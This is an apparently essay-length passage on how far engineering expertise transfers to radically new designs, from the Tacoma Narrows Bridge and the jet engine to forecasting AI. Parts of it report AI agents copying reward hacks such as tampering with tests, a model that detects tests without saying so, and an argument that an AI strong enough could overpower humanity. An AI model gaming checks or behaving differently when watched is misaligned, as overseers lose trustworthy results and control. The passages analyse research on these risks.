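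A simplified version of the Dee Bridge shows how this happens. Suppose engineers double the span of a rectangular beam but keep its width and the load on each foot the same. The load's greatest bending effect then quadruples. They compensate by doubling the beam's depth, which makes it four times as strong against bending. If the old beam could carry four times its expected load before breaking, so can the new one.

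But the beam can also fail by twisting sideways, and its resistance to this hasn't increased at all. The extra depth helps, but the extra length cancels the benefit. If the old beam could carry 12 times its load before twisting, the new one can carry only three times. Twisting used to be a remote danger and is now the first way the beam will fail. An engineer who checks only the bending strength will find the same comfortable margin as before. (The real girders had a more complicated shape, and some engineers blame the collapse on a fatigue crack.)

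The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did something similar. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, but the girders that stiffened its deck were only 8 feet deep, a ratio of 350 to 1. The ratio for the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened three years earlier, was 168 to 1. The theory of the day correctly implied that a long suspension bridge needs little stiffness to support traffic and withstand a steady sideways wind, but it did not cover how a deck's movement changes the wind's forces on it. Four months after it opened, the bridge twisted apart in a wind of about 42 miles per hour.

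Sibly and Walker noticed that these collapses came about thirty years apart. The next would have been due around 1970, when several steel box-girder bridges failed. Buckling in thin plates contributed to those failures, although Stephenson's team had learned to prevent it on the Britannia Bridge in the 1840s. Petroski suggested that thirty years is about one professional generation, long enough for engineers to forget why their predecessors were cautious. This is plausible, but a handful of dates is very little evidence for a cycle.

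Judging by the bridges, AI practitioners could be wrong about future systems even if nobody changes the design. A much larger transformer, or one that works unsupervised for months, could also be outside the range anyone has tested.

### Were these cases picked because the experts were wrong?

People tell the story of the 1940 committee because the committee was wrong. If experts dismiss 100 radical proposals, of which five will work, they are right 95% of the time, but every proposal that becomes famous is one they misjudged. Their 95% record doesn't show expertise either, because someone who knew nothing could match it by rejecting every proposal.

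Spinardi and Slayton argue that research on technological change has mostly studied successes, and they examine some designs that stalled. In the 1950s Handley Page claimed that its all-wing airliner would halve operating costs, helped by a system that kept air flowing smoothly over the surface. About fifty years later, a major study of aviation and the climate found that the all-wing shape and the airflow system still had the greatest aerodynamic potential. No airline was using either, so anyone who doubted in 1960 that airlines would adopt them would have been right for decades.

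Some of the best-known misjudgments were also more reasonable than they seem. In 1933 Roy Fedden, of the Bristol Aeroplane Company, predicted in an article that aircraft engines in the next decade would be "advanced but not radical". NASA calls his prediction wide of the mark, but nearly every aircraft engine in service during that decade fit it, since British squadrons didn't receive jet fighters until July 1944. Fedden was wrong, though, to expect that a radically new engine would probably appear first in cars. Sanford Moss of General Electric also had a reasonable case for giving up his early work on gas turbines. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* notes that his best design used four times as much fuel per horsepower as a piston engine.

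Expert knowledge did extend to some radical designs. In *Report on the Whittle System of Aircraft Propulsion (Theoretical Stage)*, the consulting engineer Bramson (1935) assessed Whittle's jet engine for possible investors before anyone had built it, and recommended it enthusiastically. The engine ran eighteen months later. Bramson had an advantage over Buckingham because he could analyse Whittle's actual design.

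These histories therefore can't establish how often experts misjudge radical designs. They are better evidence of how it happens, because in each case we can identify the failed assumption. Buckingham, the committee and the bridge designers all assumed that something true of the familiar design was also true of the new one, and their calculations did not reveal the mistake.

### Familiar agents in a new arrangement

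Experiments with AI agents have already produced something similar. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the person who set the task didn't intend, for example by tampering with the test that a program has to pass. Developers often measure it by giving tasks to one agent at a time. But companies increasingly use agents in teams, which changes what the model interacts with but not the model itself.

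Sumer Vaid, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), reports 17 experiments on how agents pick up cheating from one another, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plan before collecting results, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and agents that had picked up cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

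Results from single agents would have been badly misleading here, even if they were perfectly accurate. Suppose an agent working alone cheats in 1% of tasks. If 256 such agents each do one task independently, the chance that at least one cheats is

1 − 0.99^256 = 92%

So a team this size will nearly always contain a cheat for others to copy. Henderson and Clark would call this an architectural change.

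The experiments don't show how much cheating happens in the teams that companies use, where the tasks and supervision may be different. They do give some reason to trust testing. Once researchers had teams of agents to study, they could measure the problem directly, without a theory of how a model works, but they can't do this for an arrangement that doesn't exist yet.

### The argument as people make it about AI

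In his 2022 essay series "More Is Different for AI", Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, described two ways of thinking about the risks of future AI. People who take what he called the engineering approach start from present systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. People who take the philosophy approach use thought experiments to reason about extremely capable systems, often without knowing how anyone would build them. He found that each side tended to regard the other's work as confused or irrelevant.

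Steinhardt's view was at first closer to the engineers', but he came to think that their own evidence should make them take thought experiments more seriously. Machine learning had repeatedly produced abilities that earlier trends gave little sign of. For example, GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had only trained it to predict text. If large changes like this have been common, forecasters who expect none are ignoring past evidence.

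One of Steinhardt's thought experiments concerned a model that behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training. There was hardly any direct evidence for this in 2022. Auditors have since found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes detects a test without mentioning it. This is part of what he imagined, but a model can notice a test without planning to behave differently afterwards. This success doesn't show that thought experiments are generally reliable, because philosophers and engineers have imagined many things that never happened. Steinhardt also thought the philosophical side undervalued data.

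In 2021, Adam Shimi, who was then working on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), compared the field to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Scientists normally check their ideas against the thing they are studying, and engineers try a solution, see how it fails and improve it. Neither can do this directly with a system that nobody has built. Shimi didn't dismiss experiments on present systems as worthless, but he argued that researchers who use them also have to explain why the results should apply to the future system. Scientists and engineers in other fields can usually take it for granted that their results apply to what they are studying.

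He looked for such explanations in theoretical computer science, where a proof that one problem is impossible to solve also rules out solving any problem that is at least as hard. By the same reasoning, a safety method that fails on a weak model is unlikely to work on a stronger one, but success on the weak model would be much weaker evidence that it will work on the stronger one.

This only works if the new problem is at least as hard, and people can misjudge that. Buckingham showed that a jet was hopeless at 250 miles per hour. Flying at 500 was harder for a propeller, but the higher speed made the comparison more favourable to the jet, so it would have been a natural mistake to assume that 500 was harder for a jet too.

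Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most pessimistic version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Put in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers can safely learn from failure only while an AI system is too weak to overpower humanity.
2. They need their methods to work on a system that is strong enough to do so.
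3. A system in that position differs from the ones they tested, because it is more capable and has options that no earlier system had.
4. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them.
5. So the methods have to work the first time it matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't go and repair the probe after launch, and many probes have failed for reasons the tests missed.

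Their argument doesn't depend on a radical design. It rests on a difference in the system's power and situation, so it would apply to a transformer as much as to something nobody has invented. The case is more like the bridges than the jet engine, except that engineers could study the wreckage of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and build a better one, and on this argument they would not get that chance with AI.

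### Replies from people who trust iteration

Paul Christiano, who had introduced the idea of prosaic AI, answered an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He accepted that people might have only one chance with the first system that could take control, but argued that they can learn useful things before then. Researchers can study deception in weak models, train models to misbehave and see which methods catch them. On this view, the space probe is a fair but encouraging comparison, since many probes have worked on the first attempt after thorough testing on the ground.

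OpenAI has defended a policy of releasing successive systems and learning from each. In a 2025 statement on safety, it said it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single sudden jump, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers only have to apply their knowledge to systems much like the ones they learned it from. Airliner manufacturers work this way, and modern airliners are extremely safe.

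Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that however small the steps are, one of them must take developers from a system that couldn't seize control to one that could. That is true, but the size of the step still matters. A method that has worked on twenty successive models, the last nearly as capable as the one to be built next, has better support than one that has worked only on much weaker models. How much better depends on whether the dangerous behaviour develops gradually or appears only when a system has a real chance of success. In the second case, all twenty models might have behaved well only because they had nothing to gain by misbehaving.

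Programs that play Go better than any human do nothing to stop people from switching them off. This is weak evidence about an agent that can run software, send messages and make plans, because a Go program can only choose moves on a board. The example therefore gives little support to some critics' doubt that greater ability makes systems harder to control.

Bridge builders also proceeded by small steps much of the time, but this didn't protect them. Each successful bridge made the next, slightly more slender one look safe, and nobody measured how quickly the margin against twisting or wind was shrinking. Large steps didn't always lead to disaster. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had a main span of 3,500 feet, nearly twice the previous record, and is still in use. Its deck was much wider and heavier than the one at Tacoma Narrows, which made it far less likely to move in the wind.

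The Tacoma Narrows Bridge gave plenty of warning before it fell. Its deck moved so visibly that people called it Galloping Gertie, and Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington was testing models of it and had proposed ways to steady it. Iteration might have saved the bridge if the repairs had come a few weeks earlier. People who rely on iteration for AI assume that dangerous systems will give similar warnings and that developers will stop in time to act on them.

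## What can carry over to a new design

Engineers who try a radically new design still know a good deal before they begin. They may know a scientific theory that covers it, limits that apply to every design, or a trend that has continued through earlier changes. They may also have parts and tools from older devices. None of this requires experience with the new design, so it might support forecasts where measured data and working habits fail.

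### Theory that predicts the end of a design

The jet engine is Constant's main example of a presumptive anomaly. Nobody would have predicted it from the record of piston engines, which were still improving fast. Meher-Homji, in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*, notes that the power of aircraft piston engines rose from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945, and classes this growth as normal technology. The case against the piston engine and propeller came from aerodynamics.

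A short calculation shows why propellers waste power at high speed. The tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aeroplane while it also goes round, so its speed through the air is

√(V² + (πnD)²)

where V is the speed of flight, n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. If a 10-foot propeller turns 1,400 times a minute, the turning alone moves its tips at 500 miles per hour. When the aeroplane flies at 250 miles per hour, the tips move at 559. When it flies at 500, they move at 707, which is faster than sound at 30,000 feet. Shock waves then form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power. A designer could work this out in 1928, when the fastest aeroplane in the world flew at just over 300 miles per hour.

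Aerodynamics also suggested a replacement. Most engineers had dismissed gas turbines for aircraft because the compressor and the turbine wasted too much energy. But the blades in both parts behave like small wings, so people who understood wings could design better blades. Alan Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, set out a theory of blade design based on this idea in 1926.

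Small gains in efficiency make a large difference because a gas turbine engine uses most of its turbine's work to drive its compressor. In an engine at sea level that compresses air fourfold and heats it to 750°C, a perfectly efficient turbine would produce 2.4 units of work for every unit that a perfectly efficient compressor needed. If both are 65% efficient, the turbine delivers 0.65 × 2.4 = 1.56 units and the compressor takes 1/0.65 = 1.54, which leaves only 0.02 units. If both are 80% efficient, the turbine delivers 1.92 units and the compressor takes 1.25, which leaves 0.67.

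Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, recalled "a curious tendency" to assume that the low efficiencies were inevitable. He disagreed, and he also saw that flight would help, because cold air takes less work to compress and the air at high altitude is very cold. At −50°C, the perfect turbine would produce 3.1 units for every unit the compressor needed, so even parts with 65% efficiency would leave 0.47 units. The aeroplane's forward motion would also do some of the compressing.

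Whittle began thinking about this in 1928, as an air force cadet. Three men in Germany reached similar conclusions in the 1930s: Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen; Herbert Wagner, who ran airframe development at Junkers; and Helmut Schelp, an official at the air ministry. None of the four designed piston engines for a living. The British Air Ministry turned Whittle down, and so did the firms he approached in 1930. Wagner thought Junkers's engine division was too cautious and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, kept his project secret from it.

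If several people reach the same conclusion independently, it probably follows from theory they share rather than a lucky guess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) calls the two men independent inventors. But Whittle had published a patent, and the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* records that the German Trade Commission in London bought copies, which went to German research institutes and aircraft makers. The two inventors' agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

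The theory showed that a jet could work, but Whittle still had to design most of the engine. He aimed for 600 miles per hour at about 70,000 feet, and the first aeroplane with one of his engines reached 334 miles per hour. When his first engine ran in April 1937, it repeatedly raced out of control, partly because fuel had collected unnoticed in the combustion chamber. The compressor performed far worse than he had assumed, and some of the fuel burned only after it had passed the turbine. A forecaster with the same theory in 1930 could have predicted that jets would probably beat propellers at high speed, but not when they would do so or what problems engineers would meet first.

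Correct theory can also lead people to abandon a design too early. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, which have a single layer of adjustable weights, cannot compute certain functions. Networks with more layers can compute them. The proofs applied only to the single-layer version, just as Buckingham's verdict applied only to the version of the jet he had analysed, but many researchers took them as a reason to give up on neural networks.

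AI practitioners have had something like a presumptive anomaly for one component, attention. It compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and a text ten times as long requires about 100 times as many. Anyone could calculate in 2017 that very long texts would require a great deal of computation, and researchers were working on substitutes well before agents needed such texts. However, this calculation predicted only how much computation a model would need, not what it could learn.

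### Parts and tools from older devices

Even a radically new device usually contains a lot that is old. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) explains why. It defines a radical invention as one that achieves a purpose by a principle new to that purpose. The inventor needs parts to make the principle work, and each part poses its own problem, which may lead to further problems. This continues until the inventor can solve every remaining problem with something that already exists.

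In 1929, while searching for a principle, Whittle considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine-driven propeller, and a ducted fan driven by a piston engine. All of these ideas came from devices made for other purposes. He then thought of keeping the duct and replacing the piston engine with a turbine.

Whittle's first engine also depended on older industries. British Thomson-Houston, which made steam turbines, built most of it. The compressor wheel was made of an aluminium alloy that Rolls-Royce had developed for piston engines. He felt he knew too little about combustion, so he asked makers of oil burners at a trade fair for help. Most thought his requirements far too strict, but one agreed to try.

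The borrowed parts had to do much more than before. As far as Whittle knew, no single-stage compressor of this type had raised the pressure of air more than 2.5-fold, and he needed fourfold. A turbine wheel about 16.5 inches across had to deliver more than 3,000 horsepower. Some of the worst faults came from how the parts affected each other. The combustion chamber heated the air on its way into one of the compressor's two intakes, which made it harder to compress. In the bend between the compressor and the combustion chamber, some of the air flowed backwards. Whittle had planned to test the parts separately but gave this up as too slow and expensive. Separate tests would probably not have revealed either fault.

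Tools for testing can carry over too, and the Wright brothers made very good use of one. In 1901 their glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, and tried up to 200 small wing shapes in it. They also found an error in the standard formula for lift,

L = kSV²C

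where S is the wing's area, V is its speed, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. Engineers had used 0.005 for k since the eighteenth century. The Wrights found that it was about 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by half. Their tunnel tests also showed that long, narrow wings worked better than short, broad ones. They rebuilt the glider accordingly, and in 1902 it flew well.

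The Wrights then used their wing measurements to design propellers. They couldn't find a usable theory of propellers, so they treated each blade as a wing moving along a spiral and calculated its thrust from the measurements. The resulting propellers were about 75% efficient. The data carried over because the Wrights correctly understood what a wing and a propeller have in common.

The French pioneers relied mostly on test flights. After a crash they knew that something was wrong but often not what it was, and each attempt could take months. In October 1905 the Wrights flew 24 miles in one flight. More than a year later, the best flight in France was about 220 metres. Tunnel tests were one reason for the Wrights' lead, but they had also worked harder on control and had practised on gliders. Arthur lists control as one of four problems they had to solve, along with the wing, the engine and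 the propeller.

Thin curved wings do better than thick ones in a small, slow wind tunnel, but at full size and speed a well-shaped thick wing can do as well or better, and it has room inside for a strong frame. Nobody noticed this bias for years, and most designers kept to thin wings until German engineers tested thick ones under more realistic conditions during the First World War. Practitioners who choose between AI designs by training small models run a similar risk of rejecting a design that might do better at full scale.

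Assumptions carry over along with parts and tools, and some are wrong. When Gary Starkweather developed the laser printer at Xerox, people thought that intense laser light would gradually make the coating on a copier's drum less sensitive. His tests showed that it didn't. He did have a problem with the spinning, many-faced mirror that swept the beam across the drum. Neighbouring faces had to line up to within 6 arc-seconds, about a six-hundredth of a degree, and machining the mirror that precisely would have cost too much. Starkweather, whose main expertise was optics, added a lens that corrected the error. His older knowledge was useful here because the problem was optical.

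Arthur thinks such expertise is essential because radical inventions come from people with long practical experience of the effects they use, who know what is unlikely to work and whom to ask. But Meher-Homji observes that outsiders often start technological revolutions, with the jet as his main example. Both descriptions fit Whittle, an outsider to the engine industry who had known about turbines since childhood. Meher-Homji also notes that established companies often regain control once the new device works, which suggests that much of what they know about making and testing things is still useful.

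Experience can be a good basis for judging a new design if it involves the effect that the design uses. A language-model developer knows a lot about networks that learn by gradient descent. That knowledge would help in judging another system of this kind, including the one LeCun proposes, but would help less with a system that learned in some other way. The person who knows most about how that system would learn might now be studying animal brains or designing chips, and forecasters can't yet tell which.

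### Limits that apply to every design

Physical laws don't change when engineers change a design. Vincenti (1995), in *The Technical Shaping of Technology*, uses Thomas Edison's electric lighting system, which Edison developed between 1877 and 1882, to show how little choice such laws can leave. Two were especially important. Ohm's law relates the current I through a wire or lamp to the voltage V across it and its resistance R:

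I = V/R

Joule's law gives the power P that the current produces, as light and heat in a lamp or as wasted heat in a wire:

P = RI² = VI

Edison decided that customers should be able to switch each lamp on and off by itself. Much of the system follows from that decision:

1. If the lamps form a single chain, switching one off breaks the circuit and puts out the rest. So each lamp needs its own connection to the supply.
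2. The currents of all the lamps then add up in the main wires. If n lamps each use power P, the total current is nP/V.
3. If the main wires have resistance r, they waste r(nP/V)² as heat. Compared with the power that the lamps use, this is a share of nPr/V².
4. A lamp's resistance R equals V²/P, so the share is simply nr/R.

Suppose Edison wants to light 1,000 lamps and waste no more than 10% of the power in the wires. If each lamp has a resistance of 100 ohms, the wires can have a total resistance of up to 0.01 ohms. If each lamp has a resistance of 1 ohm, the limit is 0.0001 ohms, which takes 100 times as much copper. Copper was expensive, so Edison needed high-resistance lamps, while most earlier inventors had made low-resistance ones.

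This conclusion depends on Edison's decision about switches and the price of copper as well as on physics. Vincenti treats the price of copper as a separate, economic constraint. He also lists other constraints, such as the properties of materials, the need for components to work together and the general state of the art. He says that he reasons as a modern engineer who knows the outcome. Edison and his team had to discover the argument as they went, so a forecaster in 1877 might not have found it.

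From the mid-1880s, engineers used alternating current and transformers to send electricity at a high voltage and lower the voltage near the customer. Joule's law still determined how much energy the main wires lost as heat. But the rule that lamps needed a high resistance, which engineers had derived from that law for the old design, no longer applied because the high voltage kept the current in those wires low.

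A law can still give a useful number for something that nobody has built. To make an atomic bomb, American engineers had to separate uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238. One method pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter kind passes slightly faster. Arthur notes that one unit could enrich the uranium by a factor of at most 1.0043. To get from 0.7% uranium-235 to 90%, the ratio of the two kinds has to rise about 1,250-fold, which takes

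ln(1,250)/ln(1.0043) ≈ 1,660

units in a row, even if every one works perfectly. An engineer could calculate the rough size of the plant before anyone had made a good barrier. This calculation gave no warning that the gas would corrode the seals on pumps and pipes, a problem that required a new material, Teflon.

Energy sets a similar limit for AI. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, uses about 700 watts and can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules. A training run of 10^27 operations on such chips therefore needs at least 7 × 10^14 joules. Over 100 days, this is a steady 81 megawatts, before cooling and idle time. The result applies to any architecture that needs that many operations on those chips, including one that nobody has invented yet.

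A new design might need far fewer operations, and better chips will use less energy for each one. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 chip uses more than 200 million times as much per operation. Each operation involves many bits, but the gap is still so large that the limit is almost no help in predicting the next ten years. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so energy doesn't rule out a much smaller system with human abilities.

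The supply of training text could also be a constraint. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. This matters a great deal for today's language models. But a person who heard 20,000 words a day for twenty years would hear about 150 million, roughly a ten-thousandth of the text that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The need for trillions of words evidently belongs to one design, like the need for high-resistance lamps, rather than to learning in general.

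In long-run forecasts, these limits are most useful for estimating how much computation people will be able to afford. Estimating what that computation will achieve requires knowing how ability depends on computation, and practitioners have measured that only for existing designs.

### Trends that continue through a change of design

In a 2007 study, the economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing back to clerks who did sums by hand. He estimated that performance had since improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. In that time, electrical relays replaced gears, and vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits followed. Computing kept getting cheaper even though each change was radical for the people who made the parts.

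Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards. A forecaster who extended the pre-war trend would have badly underestimated the computers of 1970. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) mentions this long-run acceleration and suggests that a steady yearly rate of improvement may be a reasonable approximation only over about fifty years or less.

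Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far such forecasts usually miss. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by the same average amount each year, plus a random shock. Shocks don't cancel out afterwards, so a bad year permanently raises the path. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The first term covers future shocks. The second covers the chance that the forecaster has the trend itself slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year.

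Suppose K is 0.2 and the forecaster has data on ten yearly changes and looks ten years ahead. The variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/10) = 0.8. Its square root is 0.89, so one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4. If cost has been falling by about 10% a year, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost, and one standard deviation either way gives a range from 15% to 90%.

That range is too narrow in practice. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same ten changes, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and raises the factor to 2.8. Farmer and Lafond also found that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. The factor is about 3.9 with both corrections, using the amount of carry-over that best fits their data. The range then runs from about 10% to 140% of today's cost, so the technology could well become more expensive.

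Farmer and Lafond tested the method on historical data. Using only six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with time much as the corrected formula predicts, though at long horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast. They also applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their central forecast for 2024 was about $0.27. The actual price was roughly $0.10, well below the forecast but within two standard deviations.

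The test was easier than a real forecast in one respect. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, but nobody could have known in advance which 13 to drop. Nuclear power, one of those dropped, became available at about the same time as solar cells, but its cost rose two- or threefold while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000.

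Most of the 53 technologies are also chemicals with fairly short records, so many of them may never have gone through a radical change. The size of the shocks differs enormously between technologies. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates and the simplest formula, again with ten yearly changes and a ten-year horizon:

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | K | One standard deviation |
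|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (United States) | 2% | 0.02 | Factor of 1.1 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | Factor of 2.0 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | Factor of 2.9 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | Factor of 41 |

DNA sequencing changed radically in the 2000s, when machines that read millions of fragments at once replaced a much slower method. The cost of sequencing continued its downward trend, but a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of 41 is of little use. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster generally have larger shocks to their costs.

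In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group, reported on its search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate all at once. The researchers had looked for trends where they suspected jumps, so we should expect fewer in a random sample. They also studied mostly performance and records, such as the height of buildings, while Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and a new device can far exceed earlier records long before it is cheap.

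The ten jumps don't match the cases of radical design. The first nuclear weapons produced one of the jumps, and they used a new principle. The George Washington Bridge produced another, although it was a suspension bridge like many before it. The jet engine was a radical design but isn't among the ten. The official air speed record rose from 194 miles per hour at the end of 1920 to 469 in April 1939, or 4.9% a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 640 by November 1945, when a British jet set the next record, 606.

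A person who knew nothing about engines could have forecast the speed of the first record-breaking jet to within 6% by extending the trend in earlier speed records. But the accuracy depended on which years they used. The record barely rose between 1934 and 1939, as propellers neared their limits, and someone who extended only those years would have predicted 513 mph.

For explosives, theory was a much better guide than the trend. Chemical explosives had improved slowly for centuries, and nothing in that trend suggested a bomb thousands of times as powerful for its weight. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Meher-Homji quotes Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman in 1945, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's experience was with chemical explosives, which work on a different principle.

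The best-known trend of this kind in AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It gives models software tasks, measures how long skilled people need for each one, and estimates the length of task a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Reasoning models had arrived only a few months earlier. The upward trend continued with them, but results from the most recent models suggested that the length was now doubling about every four months.

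Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could handle tasks of about an hour. Doubling every seven months implied about 2.4 hours for a model released nine months later, and doubling every four months implied 4.8. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, was 4 hours 49 minutes, close to the four-month prediction. But METR had too few long tasks to measure the model precisely, and its margin of error, from under two hours to more than 20, included both predictions. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to score, so the trend is weak evidence about work that is neither.

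Farmer and Lafond's results suggest how uncertain a longer forecast would be. By their rough rule, a technology that improves as fast as METR's seven-month trend would have a K of about 0.9. With six years of data, a three-year forecast would have a standard deviation of about a factor of seven. From one hour in early 2025, the central forecast for early 2028 is 35 hours, and one standard deviation either side gives a range of 5 to about 250 hours. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that a rule for costs applies to task length, but a much narrower range would need some justification.

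An outsider can make all of these calculations from published figures. Farmer and Lafond deliberately used no information about how the technologies they studied worked. They recommend combining such forecasts with expert opinion, but note that for several decades experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Practitioners can add useful details, such as whether a test still measures what it used to, or how much of a trend came from spending that can't keep growing at the same rate. Some also have private information. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's researchers knew how well their unreleased reasoning model performed, while everyone else could only extend the old curve. But they knew this because they worked at OpenAI, and an accountant there who had seen the same test results could have made the same forecast.

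## How well practitioners have forecast AI

If building AI systems gives people foresight, practitioners should forecast AI better than careful outsiders who can read the same published results. Practitioners can predict the loss of a model they are about to train very accurately, but governments and journalists mostly ask what AI will be able to do, and when. Researchers have collected forecasts on those questions for years, and some can now be checked against what happened.

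### Dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when machines would match people. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. If forecasters had been able to estimate the real date, later predictions should have put it fewer years away than earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later found an error in the calculations behind that comparison.

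Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. The combined median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. The median was also 2040 among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 2050 among the most frequently cited AI researchers.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest surveys of AI researchers' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, conducted in 2016. The respondents were 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, conducted in October 2023, which had 2,778 respondents and a 15% response rate.

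Each respondent gave three pairs of answers, each consisting of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Averaging can hide a lot of disagreement. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, even though neither of them thinks the chance is close to that.

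| Survey | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | The same for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 forecasts for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the questions to respondents and don't know what caused the gap. One possible explanation is that the questions about occupations first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about examples made people more cautious.

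The wording of the question also mattered in another way. Researchers who named a year for each probability gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year put that date 34 years away. The forecast date for every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, which is a small change compared with the effects of wording.

Individual researchers' views are unstable too. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed participants from the 2016 survey three years later. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

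If building AI taught people about timing, experienced researchers should give different dates from beginners. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the dates researchers gave. Those with a first degree from Asia, however, expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the rest. Nobody knows the right date yet, so experienced researchers may still be more accurate, but these results give little reason to think that experience has taught them much about it.

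### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also ask about narrower milestones. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, researchers' 2016 forecasts of these were fairly good, though progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. The 2022 forecasts were less accurate. Researchers expected AI to need years before it could write an essay for a high-school history class or answer easily looked-up questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

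In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, without further human input, by 2050. A task counted as feasible if a leading company could achieve it within a year of trying. Less than three years later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether they fully met the condition of no further human input depends on how much people guided them. The forecast also left some chance of success by 2026, so one early result doesn't refute it. But models have since settled several other famous problems, which makes the error hard to attribute to luck.

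### Steinhardt's contest

Test scores are easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. Professional forecasters competed on a platform called Hypermind for prizes of $5,000 per question. Their forecasts for June 2022 were far too low on two of the tests:

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
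|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Progress on a video test was somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on recognising deliberately altered images was somewhat slower.

The forecasters were partly unlucky, because Google published the MATH result on the day their forecasts came due. But they hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025. By the end of 2024 the best score was 94.8%, according to the forecasting site Metaculus (Barnett 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*).

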